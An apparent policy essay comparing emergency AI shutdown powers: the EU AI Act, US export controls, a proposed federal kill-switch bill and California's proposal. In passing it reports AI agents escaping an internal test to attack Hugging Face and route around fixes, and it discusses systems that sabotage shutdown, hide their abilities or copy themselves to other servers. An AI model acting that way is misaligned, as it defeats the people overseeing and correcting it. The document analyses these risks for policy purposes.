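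Some written triggers exist. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines", which call for more oversight, and "red lines", which can halt development or release, according to Zhang and colleagues. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued that September, sort incidents into four severity levels and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. These triggers are mostly based on a model's capabilities or on harm that has already happened. Triggers based on a model's behavior are newer, and OpenAI was still developing its own in August.

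Somebody must have the authority to stop the system without asking permission. In 1898, Britain's Metropolitan Railway gave this authority to everyone likely to be near an obstruction on the line, from engine drivers to gatekeepers, by having them carry small explosive charges that warned the next train to stop. The rules also required a driver who heard a charge go off and then received no further signal to treat the silence as a sign of danger.

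OpenAI's responders can now end an experiment when they receive the most severe alerts, and the company is working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the alert. But the published policies don't name the person who would decide whether to withdraw a model from the public.

The people who will stop the system should practise beforehand. In July 2013 firefighters put out a locomotive fire above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. This left the train unsafe, because the air brakes slowly lost pressure with the engine off. The train, loaded with crude oil, rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

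A rehearsal can reveal this kind of mistake before a real emergency does. Practising a full shutdown might have shown OpenAI that its staff lacked a complete list of running versions. In Australia, a drill might have revealed how slowly a serious warning would travel from the public inbox. Services Australia rated the break-in low-impact, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on September 19, nine days after the email. The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review. OpenAI's plan after the July attack includes regular automated attacks on its own defences, but no exercise in which staff practise halting a model. Of the six conditions, rehearsal has the least evidence behind it.

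A fallback has to work under the conditions of the emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attackers' logs with leading hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. Customers who plan to rely on a fallback model have the same reason to test it beforehand.

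Finally, nothing essential can depend on the system, or the people responsible will hesitate to stop it or hurry to restart it. Much of OpenAI's research depended on its package server, which is presumably why engineers had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident on July 5. The agents soon found another way through. After the attack, OpenAI cut the server off from its research environments entirely. The Medicare portal was easier to do without because it only published statistics. Officials confirmed the flaw, discussed what closing the site would disrupt, and took it offline the same day.

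## Who can order a shutdown, and what would the order reach?

Services Australia could close its Medicare portal because it ran the portal, but it had no such control over the OpenAI model that had broken in. Australia had no binding AI law as of July 2026, and neither did Britain, Canada, India or several other countries that Perez checked.

The European Union can order a dangerous general-purpose model off its market. The United States has no law written for that purpose, though in June its government used export controls to get much the same result from Anthropic. Proposals in Congress and California would create such laws. All of these powers work best against hosted models, and none could recover weights that people have already copied.

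### Powers that already exist

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect in August 2026.

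The Commission can act before any harm occurs if it considers a measure necessary and appropriate, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the authorities when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. So if a jailbreak for Heron appeared, the Commission could in principle order Heron's withdrawal before anyone attacked a water utility. It might not do so quickly, because the scientists can't demand access to a model or force anyone to act on their findings, and Perez notes that the article sets up no emergency procedure. A provider could presumably challenge the order in the EU's courts, but this wouldn't normally suspend it. The Act has no rules on how a withdrawn model returns.

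The power covers only a model's presence on the European market, so Heron's maker could comply and keep selling Heron in Brazil. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, so the power probably didn't cover it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, require a stop button or something similar, but the button is for the people overseeing the system, and no public authority can press it.

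The American order of June 12 is harder to classify, because the Commerce Department used a law about foreign access to address a safety problem. The commerce secretary made the decision before any known harm, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The order legally covered only foreign nationals, so a company that could check citizenship might have kept serving every American, including criminals such as someone planning to sabotage a local water utility.

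Export controls also provide limited means of appeal. The 2018 statute behind them exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, and the June order had no end date. Perez approves of how the models came back in stages after a repair and a government test, but no statute required any of this. Export controls would also do little about an open-weight model, because American export rules generally exempt published technology.

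The government has avoided creating anything more direct. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed a week before the June order, tells officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The relevant section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with Trump in September, covers internal controls and outside audits but not halting a system. Federal regulators can act against particular misuses. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, obtained an order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Such orders usually follow an investigation of harm already done.

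South Korea's law is the best fit for a pre-emptive shutdown. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". But the recipient can refuse for good cause, and Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no institution to support it, would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended, mainly when its provider refuses to correct violations, and they designed those rules mostly to control information.

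Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and counted seven binding stop requirements. Only the EU's, South Korea's and Vietnam's provide for stopping an AI system that is already running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, according to U.S. House records. It had one cosponsor. The bill went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, the last step listed in Perez's study, which is dated early October. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and someone would have to reintroduce it.

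The July 13 draft for the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Secretary of Homeland Security make rules requiring large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, including by suspending a single account or a pattern of use. In an emergency, the Secretary could order a company to use those abilities. The Secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate.

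Before ordering anything, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Evidence that one is about to occur isn't enough.

Some of these incidents don't have to harm anyone, though. An incident occurs if a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring. Another occurs if a system gets out of control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The only other kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million.

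This makes the bill partly pre-emptive when the system itself misbehaves. If an agent at a power company disabled its own monitoring, the Secretary could have it stopped before it caused a blackout. The bill is much weaker when people misuse a system. A published jailbreak for Heron is not obviously a covered incident. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken Heron pursues a goal its developer never intended, but that stretches a definition evidently written for systems that act on their own. If that argument failed, the Secretary would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Ten attacks on water utilities costing $1 million each would reach only a tenth of the damage threshold.

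The bill probably wouldn't have supported the June order either. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and the bill excludes whatever happens in structured testing. OpenAI might have claimed the same exclusion for the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The government would presumably answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

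Under the bill, the Secretary must consider rules requiring companies to prepare a staged response to a credible risk of a covered incident, from slowing a model down to shutting it down. But the Secretary does not have to adopt this requirement, and it concerns what companies must be able to do. An emergency order would still require an incident to have already happened.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or programming interface, if computing worth more than $100 million went into developing it and they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This plainly targets companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the wording may exempt new systems. If the revenue must come from the particular system, the bill would not have covered Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing the year before.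 The Secretary could fix this, since the bill requires the department to update the definitions every year.

The bill appears to cover a cloud company that earns more than $500 million from hosting somebody else's open-weight model, so the Secretary could order it to stop. That would be useful because it would remove the easiest way to run the largest models. But the bill doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights and sells no access, and a capable model may have cost too little to qualify. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing for the final training run of its V3 model, released in 2024, at under $6 million. The bill also gives the Secretary no way to stop a saboteur from running Heron on his own computer.

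Under this bill, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks that confirmation. Preserving the weights and records protects the evidence, but it also means that a Heron too dangerous to run would stay in storage, where somebody could steal it. If a model's weights are already public, other people can run their own copies, so preserving the company's copy does no further harm, but shutting it down has limited benefit.

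The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. In 30 days, the American penalty would reach $600 million, the EU's maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

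The bill doesn't provide for an end to the order. It sets no expiry date, doesn't list what the company must fix, and doesn't assign an official to decide whether the model may return.

### California's second attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to write down in advance when they would do so. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability. The bill would not have let the state order a running model stopped. Perez says the federal bill was the first American proposal to include that power. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, recalled that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised SB 1047, complaining among other things that some requirements were technically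 infeasible. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but the office that receives the reports has no power to interrupt a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't provide that power either.

The incidents of summer 2026 brought the idea back. Governor Newsom's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order didn't require a shutoff, but Newsom asked experts to consider one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The state published their conclusions in November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's press release, *Governor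 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists mandatory standards, independent testing, a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The company would have the first chance to contain the problem. The state could step in if the company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, or if it couldn't, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* paraphrases the threshold as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Unlike the federal bill, the proposal would therefore let officials act before anything has happened.

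The new power might not cover Heron, though. Current state law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. If the new power used that definition, a jailbreak that endangered one town's water might not qualify, while one that endangered a large city's probably would.

An order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its guidance. These rules handle the end of a shutdown better than anything in the federal bill, although the state would still have to decide what counts as proof that the danger has passed.

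Al Bayan describes shutdown protocols that companies would draw up with their cloud providers, covering training runs and agents as well as public access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The newspaper also reports that the state's experts concede that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers, which is the most important point for open-weight models.

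None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". A ballot measure is another possible route. *All Initiatives*, from the Legislative Analyst's Office, includes a proposal for a state commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

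| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | US export controls, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force; order lifted June 30 | Not enacted | Recommendation only |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Evidence | Measure judged necessary and appropriate | None disclosed | A covered incident "has occurred" | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control |
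| Before harm? | Yes | Yes | Only if the system itself misbehaves | Yes |
| What it reaches | Models on the EU market | Foreign access; in practice everyone | Large hosted services | Large developers, with their cloud providers |
| Appeal | EU courts | Very limited | Secretary, then appeals court; order stays in force | Courts; order stays in force unless a court blocks it |
| What ends it | Not specified | Government's choice | Not specified | Imminent danger has passed |

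### An official or a judge?

Anthropic backs a bill that would leave the decision to a federal judge. American safety law has examples of both court orders and orders that regulators issue themselves. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, so the labor secretary has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator is also expected to go to court, but when that is impracticable it can issue its own order for up to 60 days. The aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without going to court.

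A judge is a good check on a government that acts on thin evidence or out of spite. In June a judge could have asked the government for the national-security finding that it never disclosed. But judges are slow compared with an agent that can steal hundreds of passwords in an afternoon, and few could assess a claim about a model's hacking ability without help.

The environmental regulator's approach seems the best compromise. An official can act at once for a short fixed period, and a judge must approve anything longer. Perez recommends something similar. He wants orders to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and expire quickly unless the government shows again that they are necessary. They would also set out the conditions for resuming and who certifies that the company has met them, and affected parties would get a prompt review.

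Even a court ruling against a shutdown may not end it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because it assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a new one with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An official who suspended every leading AI model because one had a jailbreak would invite the same objection, that the order treated them all as equally dangerous.

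### Who supplies the evidence?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. California's proposal, which came later, answers some of these questions on paper. The federal bill gives a good answer on who would use a kill switch and a poor one on when its use would be justified.

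A harder problem is that officials would mostly rely on information from the company they might shut down. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. The developer designs the tests, interprets the results and often decides whether the threshold for a stop has been met. Under the federal bill, a company must report an incident within 15 days, and its report gives the Secretary grounds for an order against it. Fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules are some incentive to report anyway, but they apply only if someone discovers the violation.

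Hospitals and banks that use a model may see its failures before the developer does. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities. Perez proposes that they report to both at the same time, and that credible evidence from a user should trigger a formal evaluation with a deadline for a reasoned decision.

California's experts want licensed auditors to test models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. But Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models for AI companies, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. This is probably the most valuable safeguard in the proposal, because an official who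 can't judge the evidence will either order unnecessary shutdowns or wait until a disaster happens.

### Political misuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses, and four months later it forced the company's best models offline. There is no public evidence that the second decision was punishment for the first, and several companies had warned officials about the jailbreak. But because the government didn't publish its evidence, outsiders can't easily rule out retaliation.

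California has conflicts of interest too. Its attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents the same week the state proposed the shutdown power. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, attacked Trump when he announced the proposal. A company that received a shutdown order from California might reasonably question the state's motive.

The federal bill has some protection against this, since the Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress, and a court could review it. Another provision, which has drawn too little suspicion, would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law, or merely the company's terms of service. The draft doesn't clearly let the Secretary order such a suspension without a covered incident, but officials could informally pressure a company to suspend an account,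 and a journalist or activist who lost one that way might never learn why.

The best reply to this objection is that governments already have improvised powers, as the June order showed. A statute with stated grounds, published reasons and a time limit would make abuse easier to detect and challenge. That argument works only if the statute replaces the improvised powers, but the federal bill does not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

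### No single switch

Perez's main objection to the phrase "kill switch" is that a running agent has no single switch, only six places where it can be partly halted. No law he surveyed provides for stopping an agent at several of them at once. No law in force covers three of the six: the servers that a deployment runs on, the processors and the electricity supply.

The EU's rules make this worse in one respect. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the provider's legal duties. The company that trained the underlying model may still be running it, but it then owes the new provider only information and reasonable technical help. The duty to act can therefore move to the firm less able to stop the system.

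This objection is much weaker for an ordinary hosted model like Fable 5, which went offline within hours of an order to one company. A developer can, for practical purposes, shut down a chatbot by turning off its own servers. The objection matters most for an agent that has already sent instructions to other firms' systems, and for a model that many hosts run independently.

Perez would put a duty on everyone who controls one of the places. Cloud companies, model-hosting sites and the services that connect agents to their tools would all have to agree on a plan before anyone deploys the system, maintain the ability to stop it, and follow emergency orders. California's idea of sharing shutdown protocols with cloud providers is a step in this direction. The plan would also need a way to check that a stop command is genuine, since an attacker could otherwise fake one and shut down, for example,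 a hospital's AI system.

Voluntary cooperation is a poor substitute for the power to order a shutdown. After the Conficker worm began spreading across the internet in November 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because people would quit.

Some researchers would go further and build the control into the processors, which would stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their licences. Machines running a dangerous model would stop when their licences ran out, so a regulator wouldn't have to find them all. Of the proposals here, only this one might eventually stop copied weights from being run, and only on new chips, because hardware already sold has no such lock. It would also give whoever renews the licences power over every computation on those chips, including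 harmless ones.
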